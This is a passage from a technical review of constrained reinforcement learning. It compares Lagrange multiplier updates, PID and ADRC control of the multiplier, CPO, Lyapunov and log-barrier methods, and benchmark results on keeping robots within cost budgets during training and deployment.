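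Paternain and colleagues extend the result to neural networks that can approximate every policy closely. If the network's action probabilities differ from the desired ones by at most ε in total in every state, the discounted visit frequencies differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 this bound is 100ε, so the network must be quite accurate to keep the gap small. The learner must also find the best policy for each λ, which is difficult even without a constraint.

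### What a zero gap leaves open

As with the two corridors, the actions tie at one penalty (here λ = 1), but that penalty does not determine the feasible mixture. No rule for adjusting λ can change this if the learner breaks ties in favour of a single action.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a guarantee for the whole sequence of actions. They assume that a strictly feasible policy exists, the costs are bounded, and the cost estimates are unbiased. The long-run average cost then meets the budget with probability 1, and the long-run average reward is within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where B is the largest amount by which one round's cost can differ from the budget. In the example, B = 0.7, so the reward falls short by at most 0.0245 when η = 0.1. The guarantee does not apply if the designers stop at some round and release that round's policy. The example's round 18 policy has a cost of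 1, and its round 19 policy never earns any reward.

A zero duality gap ensures that the value is right, but releasing a good policy also requires something like a mixture policy or an algorithm with a proof about its last iterate. Some later work overlooks this distinction. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, write that the method is guaranteed to converge to the optimal policy with infinite data because the duality gap is zero. The two-action example has a zero gap and unlimited data, but the learner's policy never converges.

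### How much excess cost the multiplier allows

The update also gives an exact account of the cost during training. Each round adds η times the excess cost to λ. As long as λ never has to be clipped at 0, adding up the updates over K rounds gives

sum of (cost − d) over K rounds = (λ_K − λ_0)/η.

In the first 15 rounds of the example, the excess is 15 × 0.7 = 10.5, which equals 1.05/0.1. The excess is a signed sum, so a round under budget cancels part of the excess from a round over budget. After round 15 the sum stays between 9.7 and 10.6, so the learner never makes up for its early excess. The average still approaches the budget, falling to 0.40 after 100 rounds and 0.31 after 1,000, because the same excess is spread over more rounds.

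A larger step reduces the early excess, as the table shows.

| η | Risky rounds at the start | Range of λ in the later cycle | Signed excess in the later cycle | Long-run share of risky rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15 | 0.97 to 1.06 | 9.7 to 10.6 | 30% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.7 to 1.6 | 0.7 to 1.6 | 30% |
| 10 | 1 | 0 to 7 | keeps falling | 25% |

With η = 10, the first risky round raises λ to 7. Three safe rounds then lower it to 4, 1 and −2, and the algorithm clips the −2 to 0. Clipping discards part of the credit for those safe rounds, so the learner takes the risky action only a quarter of the time and misses some reward it could safely have earned. Whenever clipping occurs, the formula gives only an upper limit on the signed excess.

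In this example, large swings in λ do no harm until clipping begins, because the choice of action depends only on whether λ is below 1. With neural networks, such swings can destabilise training well before then. Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, note that λ can grow very large early in training, while the policy is still far from meeting the constraint, and that many algorithms are sensitive to this. They therefore divide the whole training signal by 1 + λ, which keeps it in a fixed range without changing the relative weight of reward and cost.

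The two-timescale theory requires λ to change slowly, but under the excess formula, slower changes lead to more violations during training. Starting with a higher λ helps if the designers can guess the right value. In the example, starting λ at 1 avoids the early excess altogether, but starting it at 2 leads to 34 rounds that are safe but earn no reward.

### PID control

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treat the oscillation as a problem in control engineering. The usual update adds up past errors, which engineers call integral control. A thermostat that worked this way would keep turning up the heating until the room was already too warm. Stooke and colleagues add a proportional term, which reacts to the current error, and a derivative term, which reacts to its rate of change. With e_t as the excess cost in round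 t, the rule is

λ_t = max(0, K_p e_t + K_i × (sum of past e) + K_d × (change in e)).

The constants K_p, K_i and K_d set the strength of the proportional, integral and derivative terms. The usual update has K_p = K_d = 0 and K_i = η.

A variation on the example shows why the proportional term helps. Suppose the learner changes its probability p of taking the risky action gradually, at a rate of κ(1 − λ) per round. With the usual update, λ keeps rising until p has fallen to 0.3, but by then λ is above 1, so p keeps falling. Treating time as continuous and ignoring the limits on p and λ gives

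p″ = −κη(p − 0.3),

which is the equation of a frictionless pendulum making small swings. If κ = η = 0.1, p swings around 0.3 for ever, with a period of about 63 rounds. The proportional term adds −κK_p p′ to the right-hand side, which acts like friction. The swings die out, and p returns to 0.3 fastest without overshooting when K_p = 2√(η/κ), or 2 in this case. The derivative term raises the penalty while the cost is climbing, even if the policy is still under budget.

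The formula for K_p contains κ, the speed at which the policy responds to λ. For a neural network, κ is unknown and changes during training, which is one reason PID control needs tuning. PID control also doesn't remove the early excess by itself. Once the cost settles at the budget, the proportional and derivative terms are zero, so the integral term must supply all of λ. If the integral term starts at zero, the total signed excess is λ/K_i, whatever the values of K_p and K_d. The proportional and derivative terms help by preventing swings and allowing a larger K_i.

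The evidence for PID control is mixed. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports archived results from HASARD, a benchmark of tasks seen through a first-person camera. PID control earned more reward than the usual multiplier update in all 18 settings. It met the cost budget in nine settings and exceeded it by 5% or less in the other nine. The usual update met the budget in three.

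*Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID control and the usual update, even after considerable tuning. On a task in which a simulated car drives to a goal, both earned a reward of 2.91. PID control had a lower mean cost, 13.7 against 16.7, but the worst 1% of its episodes had costs of at least 83, compared with at least 64 for the usual update.

Spoor, Serra-Gómez, Plaat and Moerland (2025) found in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the results of these methods are highly sensitive to λ. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, cite that study as evidence that PID control often fails to beat the usual update in practice. These results suggest that PID control can track a budget very closely when its settings suit the task, but that it can't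 be relied on to beat the usual update without tuning.

### Disturbance rejection

Active Disturbance Rejection Control (ADRC) is an engineering method for controlling systems whose behaviour changes in unknown ways. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use it to adjust the multiplier λ in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*. Their algorithm continually estimates the changes in cost caused by sampling noise and the policy's own learning, and adjusts λ to counteract them.

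It also replaces the fixed budget with a target that starts at the current cost and tightens smoothly. If the cost starts at x and is not yet changing, the target after t updates is

r(t) = d + (x − d)(1 + kt)e^(−kt),

where k sets the speed of tightening. With a starting cost of 60, a budget of 25 and k = 0.1, the target is about 51 after 10 updates, 39 after 20 and 26 after 50. This avoids a sudden jump in λ at the start, but it deliberately permits violations. The area between the target and the budget is 2(x − d)/k, which comes to 700 units of excess cost here even if the policy follows the target perfectly. The schedule makes sense in a simulator and would be hard to justify for a robot learning among people.

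On a set of standard benchmark tasks, the method reduced the rate of violations by up to 74%, their size by up to 89% and average cost by up to 67%. These are the largest reductions, so they don't show how much the method helps on a typical task. The paper also proves that the disturbance estimate is more accurate than the one implicit in integral control if one setting exceeds a stated minimum. But that minimum depends on how strongly the cost reacts to unknown influences, which a designer would have to estimate.

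### Calculating the multiplier afresh

Yu and colleagues replace the running sum with Structural Dual Adaptation, which calculates a new λ from each batch of episodes. Minimising L alone over λ for the current policy would set λ to 0 whenever the policy is under budget and to the maximum allowed value whenever it is over. They therefore add a term that penalises large values of λ and another that accounts for which episodes combine high reward with high cost. The resulting λ changes smoothly with the cost.

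If every episode in a batch has the same cost c, their formula reduces to

λ = β(2c − d),

limited to the range from 0 to 10. With their settings of β = 0.1 and a budget of 25, λ starts to rise at a cost of 12.5, reaches 1.5 at a cost of 20 and 2.5 at the budget. The policy therefore faces a penalty well before it exceeds the budget.

On a simulated four-legged robot, the share of training updates over budget fell from 38.7% with the usual multiplier to 6.7%, and on a two-legged walker it fell from 41.7% to 13.0%. The multiplier moved about ten times as much per update as the usual one, so the cost can be steady without a steady λ. Early penalties explain only part of the improvement, since a simpler version that also started penalising at half the budget still exceeded the full budget in 24.8% of updates on the four-legged robot. On a swimming robot, even the full method was over budget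 in 27.1% of updates.

Without the running sum, the learner in the two-action example no longer keeps its average cost at 0.3. If β = 1, then λ = 2 − 0.3 = 1.7 after a risky round, so the learner plays safe. After a safe round, λ is 0, so it takes the risk again. It alternates forever, with an average cost of 0.5. If β is below about 0.59, λ never reaches 1 and every round is risky.

The convergence proof of Yu and colleagues excludes this case. It covers small problems with a bonus for randomness in the policy, which makes the policy respond gradually to λ. Even on those problems, the method finds the exact optimum only if β matches the optimal multiplier, which designers do not know in advance. With other values, the final cost can settle above or below the budget. On HASARD, the method met the budget in all 18 settings, sometimes by a wide margin. On one task, its cost was 12.8 against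 a budget of 50, and it still earned more than twice the reward of PID control.

### Penalising only the excess

A fixed penalty can also meet a budget exactly if it applies only to the part of the average cost above the budget. In the example, the learner would maximise

p − w × max(0, p − 0.3).

Raising p up to 0.3 increases the reward without penalty. Above 0.3, each additional unit of p adds 1 to the reward and w to the penalty. If w is above 1, the best p is exactly 0.3, and a single policy meets the budget without oscillation. If w is below 1, the best p is 1. This threshold is the optimal multiplier, so designers don't need to know its precise value as long as they know w exceeds it.

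The penalty must apply to the policy's average cost. If the designers applied it to each action separately, the risky action would score 1 − 0.7w, and the learner would again choose it either always or never. Standard algorithms therefore cannot use the penalty directly, because it is not a simple change to the reward.

Sampling noise also makes the threshold less sharp. Suppose the learner estimates its average cost from batches of 10 actions and maximises the average penalised score over many batches. By chance, a batch can exceed 0.3 when the policy is within budget or fall below 0.3 when it is over budget. The best p is then about 0.35 for w = 1.5, 0.29 for w = 2 and 0.18 for w = 5. Larger batches bring all three values closer to 0.3.

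P3O, a 2022 algorithm, uses a penalty of this kind. In Yu and colleagues' HASARD results, it met the budget in 10 of 18 settings. On one task its costs were 176, 179 and 429 at the three levels of difficulty, against a budget of 50. We would expect this if the penalty weight was too small for that task, although inaccurate cost estimates could have contributed.

The augmented Lagrangian combines a multiplier with an excess penalty and avoids the need to choose a large enough w. It still updates λ, but adds a penalty of strength ρ that grows with the square of the excess. In the example, the best response is p = 0.3 + (1 − λ)/ρ, as long as this lies between 0 and 1. With ρ = 5 and λ = 0, the learner first chooses p = 0.5. The update then adds 5 × 0.2 = 1 to λ, and the next policy has p = 0.3 exactly. The total excess is 0.2, which is again the rise in λ (1) divided by the step size (5).

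### A multiplier for each state

A single λ applies the same penalty per unit of cost in every state, which does not suit a limit that must hold in each state separately. Suppose the learner faces the two-action choice in two rooms. The risky action earns 1 in the first room and 2 in the second, and its cost is 1 in both. If the average cost must be at most 0.3 in each room, the right multipliers are 1 for the first room and 2 for the second. With a single λ of 1.5, the learner would never take the risky action in the first room and would always take it in the second.

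Bohez and colleagues trained a neural network to output a separate λ for each state, on the assumption that similar states need similar multipliers. They used it to enforce a minimum reward at every step rather than a maximum cost, for example to make a robot walk at a steady speed while using little energy. But a network that raises λ near an obstacle may also raise it in the safe space around it, and updates from new states can erase correct values for old ones. Both effects add to the oscillation that already occurs with a single multiplier.

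The 2026 method of Zhang and colleagues uses the augmented Lagrangian to stabilise a multiplier network. For each state, it calculates the λ that the update would produce and trains the network to output it. It updates the network only once every 200 policy steps. While violations remain too large, it raises ρ by 1% at a time, to a maximum of 5.

In tests on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, the method had the best overall combination of return and cost. PID control also reduced the oscillation, but often with lower returns. When Zhang and colleagues went back to the usual gradient update for the network, the oscillation increased, which supports their explanation of its cause. Their convergence proof is less relevant to these experiments because it assumes that the return is a concave function of the policy and the cost a convex one, which is generally not true for neural network policies in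 robot tasks. They also relaxed the limit on expected discounted future cost from 0 to 0.1 to avoid overly cautious policies, so even the training constraint allowed some violations.

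## Keeping within the budget during training

A Lagrange multiplier rises in response to excess cost, so a learner that uses one usually goes over budget before it settles near the limit. Several methods are designed to keep every policy within the budget from the start, and all of them rely on information available before the learner's first action, such as a safe policy or a model of the dangers.

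### Two ways to add up violations

Let π_1, …, π_K be the policies that a learner follows in K training episodes. Its regret measures how far it went over budget along the way, and there are two versions:

signed regret = sum of (J_C(π_k) − d) over all episodes,

strong regret = sum of max(0, J_C(π_k) − d) over all episodes.

If the signed regret is zero or below, the learner met the budget on average over training. Comparing the cost rate with the budget per step is an equivalent test. If the strong regret is zero, every policy was within the budget.

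Signed regret can hide early violations. The delivery robot had 40 collisions a shift in its first 200 shifts and 9 a shift after that, against a budget of 10. The early shifts add 200 × 30 = 6,000 to its signed regret, and each later shift subtracts 1. If training continues for 6,000 of these later shifts, the signed regret falls to zero and the run meets the budget on average, but the strong regret is still 6,000.

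Oscillation has the same effect. In the two-action example, the learner takes the risky action in 310 of its first 1,000 rounds. After those rounds, its signed regret is only 10, but its strong regret is 217 and grows by 2.1 every ten rounds.

Strong regret does not measure total harm, however. A single policy that takes the risky action 30% of the time has no strong regret, yet in the long run it takes about as many risky actions as the oscillating learner. Ray and colleagues prefer the cost rate because equal sums of cost usually mean equal amounts of risk, whether or not the cost was within the budget. The cost rate is therefore more useful to a team that worries about accumulated damage, while strong regret is more useful to a team that may have to stop training early and release whatever policy it has.

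### A bound without cancellation

Until recently, guarantees for Lagrangian methods in unknown environments covered only signed regret. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) proves one for strong regret. Its algorithm, OptAug-CMDP, uses an augmented Lagrangian, whose extra penalty on excess cost stops the policy from oscillating around the budget. With high probability, the algorithm's strong regret over K episodes grows no faster than √K, ignoring logarithmic factors.

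If the regret grew exactly like √K, a run 100 times as long would have ten times the total excess but only a tenth of the excess per episode. Large violations would become rare, because the number of episodes that exceed the budget by at least some amount x is at most the strong regret divided by x. The bound does not rule out violations, which can still occur because the algorithm is designed to underestimate the cost of actions it has rarely tried, so that it will try them.

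The proof covers problems with finite numbers of states and actions. It also assumes that the designers supply a policy strictly within the budget and know its margin m, or at least a lower bound on m. The learner repeats this policy to collect data before it tries anything else. A sufficient number of repetitions is of the order of the larger of

S²AH³/((1 − ν)m) and NSAH⁴/((1 − ν)²m²),

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode and N the largest number of states to which one action can lead. The designers choose ν, the share of the margin that the safe policy must keep in the learner's estimated model. For a toy problem with S = 10, A = 4, H = 20, N = 3, m = 2 and ν = 1/2, the larger term is already about 19 million episodes. This is a worst-case figure, but it explains why the result matters more as theory than as a recipe for training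 robots.

### What a learner has to know in advance

No algorithm can rule out violations if it starts with no data, no model and no safe policy. Suppose one of two actions has a cost of 100 and the other a cost of 0, the budget is 25, and the learner doesn't know which is which. Its first policy takes the left action with probability p. The expected cost is 100p if the left action is the harmful one and 100(1 − p) if the right one is. These add up to 100, so at least one of them is 50 or more. The first policy is therefore over budget in at least one of the two possible environments.

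If the learner also has a third action, standing still, with zero cost, it can stand still three quarters of the time and try the left action in the remaining quarter, for an average cost of at most 25. This is safe only if it is known in advance that standing still has zero cost and that no action has a cost above 100. The margin between the cost of the known safe policy and the budget limits how much the learner can explore. With a smaller margin it has to explore more slowly, and with a budget of zero it cannot try any action that might be harmful.

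One unsafe event is often not enough for a learner to avoid others. Ray and colleagues point out that standard algorithms with no model and no memory of earlier episodes must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them. Once such a learner stops colliding, its new data contain no collisions to learn from.

The main methods for safe training bring different kinds of prior knowledge, and each can still fail in its own way:

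| Method | Knowledge before training | What can still cause violations |
|---|---|---|
| OptAug-CMDP | a policy strictly within budget, and its margin | deliberate optimism about untried actions |
| Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) | a starting policy within budget | errors in the predicted cost of each update |
| Lyapunov constraints | a baseline policy within budget | errors in the learned estimates of future cost |
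| C-TRPO | a starting policy strictly within budget | errors in the estimated cost and distance |
| AlwaysSafe | a model of everything that affects the cost | a mistake in that model |
| Log barrier with world models | a safe starting policy and a set of plausible models | a real environment unlike any of the models |

### CPO: predicting the cost of each step

CPO, the 2017 method of Achiam and colleagues, changes the policy in small steps and predicts the cost of each step beforehand. It has to predict because the learner can't measure a new policy's cost without running it. One update works as follows:

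1. The learner runs the current policy π_k. From these episodes it estimates the cost J_C(π_k) and the slopes g and b, which describe how reward and cost respond to small changes in the network's weights.
2. It predicts the cost after a change Δ in the weights with a straight line, J_C(π_k) + b·Δ.
3. Among all changes with a predicted cost of at most d, it looks for the one with the highest predicted gain in reward, g·Δ. The change must also stay inside the trust region, which limits the average shift in the policy's action probabilities to a set amount δ.
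4. It shortens the step if estimates from the sampled episodes show that the proposed policy would break either limit.
5. If no change inside the trust region brings the predicted cost within the budget, it takes a recovery step, which lowers the cost and ignores the reward.

Step 3 also produces a Lagrange multiplier, but CPO calculates it afresh for every update instead of adding to an old value.

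The straight-line prediction can let an update exceed the budget. Suppose the delivery robot can change only its speed x, higher speeds always deliver more parcels, and the expected number of collisions per shift is 8 + 4x + 8x². At x = 0, the expected number is 8 and the slope is 4. With a budget of 10, the linear prediction allows x = 0.5, but the expected number at that speed is 12. The next two updates bring it down to 10.2 and then to 10.0. Because the cost curve bends upwards, the number of collisions approaches the budget from above.

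Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on such errors. If the learner solves step 3 exactly, without the linear approximation, then

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)².

Here γ is the discount factor for costs, δ is the size of the trust region, and ε is the most that the new policy's choice of action changes the expected future cost in any state. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the term added to d is about 1,400. But if no time step costs more than 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so in this case the bound excludes nothing. To reduce the added term to 1 with the same γ and ε, δ would have to be about 5 × 10⁻⁹, and each update would hardly change the policy. Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that a version of the update with a full guarantee would take steps too small to be practical.

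The experimental results looked better than the bound guaranteed. CPO approximately enforced the constraint in every environment, while a multiplier method often overshot or overcorrected. A four-legged robot trained with a multiplier stayed roughly within the limit until it learned to run, at around iteration 350. Its cost then rose sharply because the right value of the multiplier, λ, rose faster than the updates could adjust it. Starting λ at 1,000 kept a simpler robot safe but could greatly reduce its reward.

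### Limits for each state and distances that respect the budget

CPO checks one number for the whole policy. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, divide the budget into an allowance L(x) for each state x, which has to cover all future cost from that state. The allowances must satisfy two conditions:

L(x_0) ≤ d, and c(x) + γE[L(x′)] ≤ L(x) in every state x.

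Here x_0 is the starting state, c(x) is the cost in state x, and x′ is the next state. The second condition requires the allowance to cover the present cost plus the discounted allowance for the next state. If a policy meets this condition in every state, adding up the inequalities along an episode shows that its expected discounted cost is at most L(x_0), and therefore within the budget. Control engineers use functions of this kind, called Lyapunov functions, to prove that a system is stable.

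The learner builds L from a baseline policy that it knows to be feasible. Suppose the baseline has a discounted cost of 15, the budget is 25 and γ = 0.99. The unused 10 units give an allowance of 0.1 per step, since 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. In each state, the new policy may choose actions that raise the expected cost by up to 0.1 above the baseline's. This new policy becomes the next baseline, and the learner recalculates the allowance.

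A robot has infinitely many states, so it would need infinitely many of these constraints. Chow and colleagues offer two approximations. One adjusts the network's weights after each update until the policy meets linear versions of the constraints, and CPO without its step-shortening check is a special case of it. The other adds a final layer to the network that corrects each action to satisfy the constraint in the current state. Unlike CPO, both can reuse data from earlier policies, which matters when episodes are hard to collect. The guarantee does not account for errors in the learned estimates, so they include a recovery rule that lowers the cost. They report a better balance of reward and constraint satisfaction than with CPO or a multiplier, and they transferred their policies to a real robot.

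C-TRPO, which Milosevic, Müller and Scherf proposed in *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024), keeps the trust region but changes how it measures distance. Policies count as further apart when the step between them uses up a large share of the margin left below the budget. With a logarithmic version of this distance, reducing the margin from 10 to 5 is as long a step as reducing it from 2 to 1. Steps towards the budget therefore shrink as the policy approaches it, and an exact update that starts below the budget can't cross it. In practice the learner estimates the cost and the distance from samples, so it can still exceed the budget.

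### Safety from a model

A model lets the learner work out what an action would do without trying it. AlwaysSafe, by Simão, Jansen and Spaan (2021), requires the designers to supply an abstract model that contains only the features relevant to safety. For the delivery robot, this might describe how its position and speed affect collisions and leave out the parcels. The learner can then calculate a feasible policy before the robot's first shift and explore the rest of the task while staying within the constraint. The proof that it never exceeds the budget depends on the abstract model being right. Designers can reasonably assume this for a machine with well-understood hazards, but not for a language model, because nobody can list all its harmful answers in advance.

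Where no such model exists, the learner can train one. As, Krause and Sukhija (2024), in *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization*, combine learned models with a penalty that starts to work before the policy reaches the limit. Their method, CERL, is based on maximising

J_R(π) + η log(d − J_C(π)),

where η is a small positive number. The logarithm falls without limit as the cost approaches the budget. An extra unit of cost is therefore worth η/(d − J_C) units of reward. With η = 5 and a budget of 25, this price is 0.25 at a cost of 5, 1 at a cost of 20 and 5 at a cost of 24. The barrier has a lasting price in reward, since it keeps even the final policy some way below the limit.

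The barrier works only if the learner knows J_C well enough. CERL trains several neural networks to predict how the robot's surroundings will respond to its actions. It evaluates each proposed policy in all of these world models and uses the highest predicted cost. The models disagree in unfamiliar situations, so the highest prediction there tends to be high, which steers the policy away from them. If one of the models is correct, a policy that satisfies the constraint in all of them also satisfies it in reality. The optimiser's own guarantee requires a safe starting policy, smooth dynamics and unbiased gradient estimates. As and colleagues concede that these assumptions are hard to meet, and that a theoretical guarantee of safe exploration is practically impossible in general.

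CERL was tested on three Safety Gym tasks with a simple robot that learned from camera images. The tasks had more obstacles than the original versions and a cost budget of 25. CERL stayed within the budget throughout training, while CPO and LAMBDA, an earlier world-model method that uses an augmented Lagrangian, needed about 1.5 million steps (1,500 episodes) to meet it. By the end of training, after 5 million steps, CERL and LAMBDA outperformed CPO, and LAMBDA did slightly better than CERL on one task.

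This is good evidence that a learned model can prevent most early violations, but it doesn't fully support the description "safe throughout". As and colleagues plotted the median of five runs, which can be within the budget even when two runs are over it. They also estimated each policy's cost from only ten episodes.

Stronger proofs exist for simpler settings. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023) develops a log-barrier method that needs no simulator and is guaranteed to converge and explore safely. According to that paper, applying the earlier general analysis of log barriers to policies would guarantee only reaching a point where small changes bring no improvement. The number of samples needed would also grow as the seventh power of the required accuracy, so halving the error would take 128 times as many samples.

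### Safety Gym and the reversal of CPO's lead

CPO lost its advantage over multiplier methods in the Safety Gym tests of 2019. The benchmark has 18 constrained environments, which combine three robots (a simple point, a car and a four-legged one called Doggo), three tasks (reaching a goal, pressing buttons and pushing a box) and two levels of difficulty. The dangers include zones to keep out of, fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects. The layout changes at random in every episode, so a robot can't memorise a safe route.

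The point and the car trained for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million. Each environment had three runs and a budget of 25. The table gives averages over all 18 environments, scaled so that PPO, a standard algorithm without a constraint, scores 1 in every column. The excess is how far the final policy is over budget.

| Algorithm | Return | Excess over budget | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
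| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO, no constraint | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

CPO had more than twice the cost rate of either multiplier method, and its final policies still exceeded the budget by more than half as much as the unconstrained policies did. Under Ray and colleagues' ranking rule, its higher return doesn't compensate for this. On Doggo, CPO's final policies exceeded the budget by slightly more than PPO's. The multiplier methods kept Doggo close to the budget, but it learned almost nothing, earning 0% and 5% of PPO's return.

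Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to approximation errors in environments harder than those in the original tests. Multiplier methods also approximate, so CPO must be more vulnerable to these errors. A plausible reason is that it does not keep track of past violations. Suppose the actual cost after each update is 3 higher than CPO predicts. With a budget of 10, CPO can then settle at a cost of 13, because each update is meant to reduce the cost by 3 and the error cancels the reduction. A multiplier would keep rising as long as the cost stayed at 13.

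The comparison was not entirely fair to CPO, because Ray and colleagues left out the learned predictor of unsafe states that Achiam and colleagues had added to the cost as a safety margin. In the original experiments, though, CPO nearly met the constraint without the predictor. Ray and colleagues also tuned all the algorithms by hand and warn that better settings may exist.

### Newer comparisons

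Newer studies mostly use Safety-Gymnasium. Wagner and colleagues describe its costs as coming from touching or moving hazards, leaving a safe region or breaking a speed limit. In the newest comparisons on it, methods that use extra knowledge perform better, but these comparisons come from the papers that propose those methods.

The method in *CAPSULE* (2026) trains a model of the robot's movements on stored data, then uses it to correct actions. Over a million training steps, it greatly reduced violations in every environment. On a one-legged hopping robot, it had the fewest violations of all the methods tested, while TRPO-Lagrangian had the most and also earned more reward. These counts come from ten evaluation episodes after each update, so they exclude the episodes the robots learned from and any harm done while collecting the stored data. Ray and colleagues instead recommend a measure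 that covers all of the learner's experience.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports that a shield, which blocks actions it predicts to be unsafe, can greatly reduce or eliminate safety violations during training on Safety-Gymnasium without lowering performance.

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides an outside test of C-TRPO, comparing it with CPO and the paper's own methods on eight tasks. One of the paper's methods had the best overall balance of return and violations. But that method replaces the budget for the whole episode with a threshold for each step, so the algorithms were not all solving the same problem.

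*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, June 2026) is a more neutral source, because its developers had no new algorithm to promote. The benchmark runs its simulation on graphics processors, 25 to 180 times as fast as Safety-Gymnasium at its peak. This let the developers train each algorithm for 500 million steps, with ten runs per task. They also measured how the number of runs affects the uncertainty of a final score. On average, the 95% confidence interval extended about 40% of the mean to either side with three runs, and 22% with five. Small differences in older studies with three runs per task, including Safety Gym, are therefore weak evidence. CPO's gap is less likely to be an accident, because it is large and averaged over 18 environments.

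Tomilin and colleagues report a version of strong regret, the average excess over the budget during training divided by the budget. For the delivery robot's first 1,000 shifts, this would be 6,000/(1,000 × 10) = 0.6. They calculated it for four algorithms on the easiest level of eight tasks, again from evaluations of the policy rather than from the training episodes.

P3O, which penalises only the excess cost, learned fastest on average and violated the constraint most on all but one task. On a task where a humanoid robot must run within a speed limit, P3O's average excess was larger than the whole budget. PID control violated the constraint less than the usual multiplier update on every task where either exceeded the budget, although the two ended training with similar results. PID control is meant to prevent overshooting, so this comparison is better evidence for it than the final scores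 in earlier studies.

On the same humanoid task, all four algorithms produced a final policy within the budget, and three of them exceeded it during training. The fourth, a trust-region method called FOCOPS, stayed within it throughout but barely learned the task. On two other tasks no algorithm exceeded the budget, though even a policy trained without a constraint ended up within it. Staying within the budget during training is therefore informative only if the robot learned something and would have exceeded the budget without the constraint. Every algorithm noticeably violated the constraint on two navigation tasks, which Tomilin and colleagues attribute to the robot having to discover which behaviours are unsafe before it can avoid them.

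The comparison does not include CPO, Lyapunov constraints, C-TRPO or any method with a learned model. No study has yet compared all the main approaches to safe training by counting their violations in the same way.

### When violations in training matter

All these benchmarks run in simulators. A team that trains only in a simulator can ignore strong regret and choose whichever algorithm gives the best final policy. It may still care about large swings in cost as a sign of unstable training, but not as a safety problem.

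Ray and colleagues expected more training to move into the real world, because simulators reproduce human behaviour poorly. Their examples include robots that work near people, programs that answer questions about medical emergencies and systems that recommend content to vulnerable users. Language models fall between simulated and real-world training. Ordinarily, a cost model scores their harmful answers and no person reads them. Training can cause real harm if a model learns from conversations with the public or can act on outside systems.

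Training on a physical robot also changes which algorithms are practical. For the humanoid in CRAX, one step represents 0.015 seconds, so a run of 500 million steps on a physical robot would take 87 days without a break. Methods that learn from less data, such as CERL, shorten training and also reduce the chances of damage, because they need fewer episodes.

Many projects fall between these extremes. A robot may train in a fenced test area, where a collision damages equipment but cannot injure a customer. Shperberg, Liu and Stone describe this situation as relaxed-exploration constrained reinforcement learning. The learner has a looser constraint during training, and the released policy has to meet the strict one:

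J_C(π_k) ≤ d_train during training, and J_C(π) ≤ d for the released policy π, with d_train ≥ d.

If the training cost limit d_train equals the final limit d, the policy has to be safe throughout training, as is usually required, but if d_train is unlimited, only the released policy has to meet the limit. The method tightens the constraints gradually, so the robot can explore freely at first and then adapt to the stricter limits.

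A looser limit helps when the strict one would keep the robot from discovering good behaviour. Tomilin and colleagues tested the extreme case on the hardest level of their tasks, training a policy with no constraint for half of the steps and with a constrained algorithm for the rest. On a walking task with hazards along the path, this worked better than applying the constraint from the start, which had produced overly cautious policies that left much of the budget unused. It didn't help on a task in which a robot moves between goals. It backfired on a task in which a robot arm had to reach a target, where every constrained algorithm except FOCOPS was still over budget at the end. Behaviour learned without a limit can evidently be hard to remove, so a team that relaxes the training budget needs to leave enough training time under the strict one.

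Designers also have to decide how much extra harm to accept in training. Suppose raising the training budget from 10 to 20 collisions a shift causes 10,000 more collisions over 1,000 shifts, but lowers the released policy's rate from 10 collisions a shift to 8. After 5,000 shifts in use, the total number of collisions, including those in training, is lower. If the collisions only scratch walls, that may be worthwhile. Few designers would accept more injuries in training for the same reason, so they need a safe starting policy or a reliable model before the robot leaves the simulator.

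## Whether the released policy meets the budget

Training produces a long sequence of policies, and the team releases one of them. The training record can be misleading about whether that policy meets the budget, even if the robot works in exactly the conditions it trained in. The averages in the record cover many policies, and the cost figures for any single policy contain errors.

### Mixture policies

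Most guarantees for multiplier methods concern an average over training. To apply them to a deployed robot, a team can store every policy from training and have the robot pick one at random to follow. The expected cost of this mixture policy is the average cost of the stored policies. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) states the usual result that, after enough rounds, the mixture's expected return is within ε of the best feasible policy's and its expected cost is at most ε over the budget.

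After 1,000 rounds of the two-action example, the mixture has an expected cost of 0.31, close to the budget of 0.3. Each stored policy, however, either always takes the risky action or never does. If the robot draws a new policy for each of thousands of episodes, its average cost will be close to 0.31. But a team that draws one policy and installs it on all its robots has a 31% chance of releasing a policy that always takes the risky action. Lu and colleagues object to mixtures in safety-critical uses for this reason.

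Mixtures also need a lot of storage. A language model with 3 billion parameters takes up 6 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 1,000 versions take up 6 terabytes. And the mixture keeps using the clumsy policies from early training.

In principle, a single policy with the same average visit frequencies can replace the mixture. In the two-action example, this policy takes the risky action 31% of the time. But to calculate it, the team must know how often each stored policy visits every state, which is practical only in small problems. Averaging the weights of the stored networks does not generally give the same policy.

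### Why the last policy can keep missing the budget

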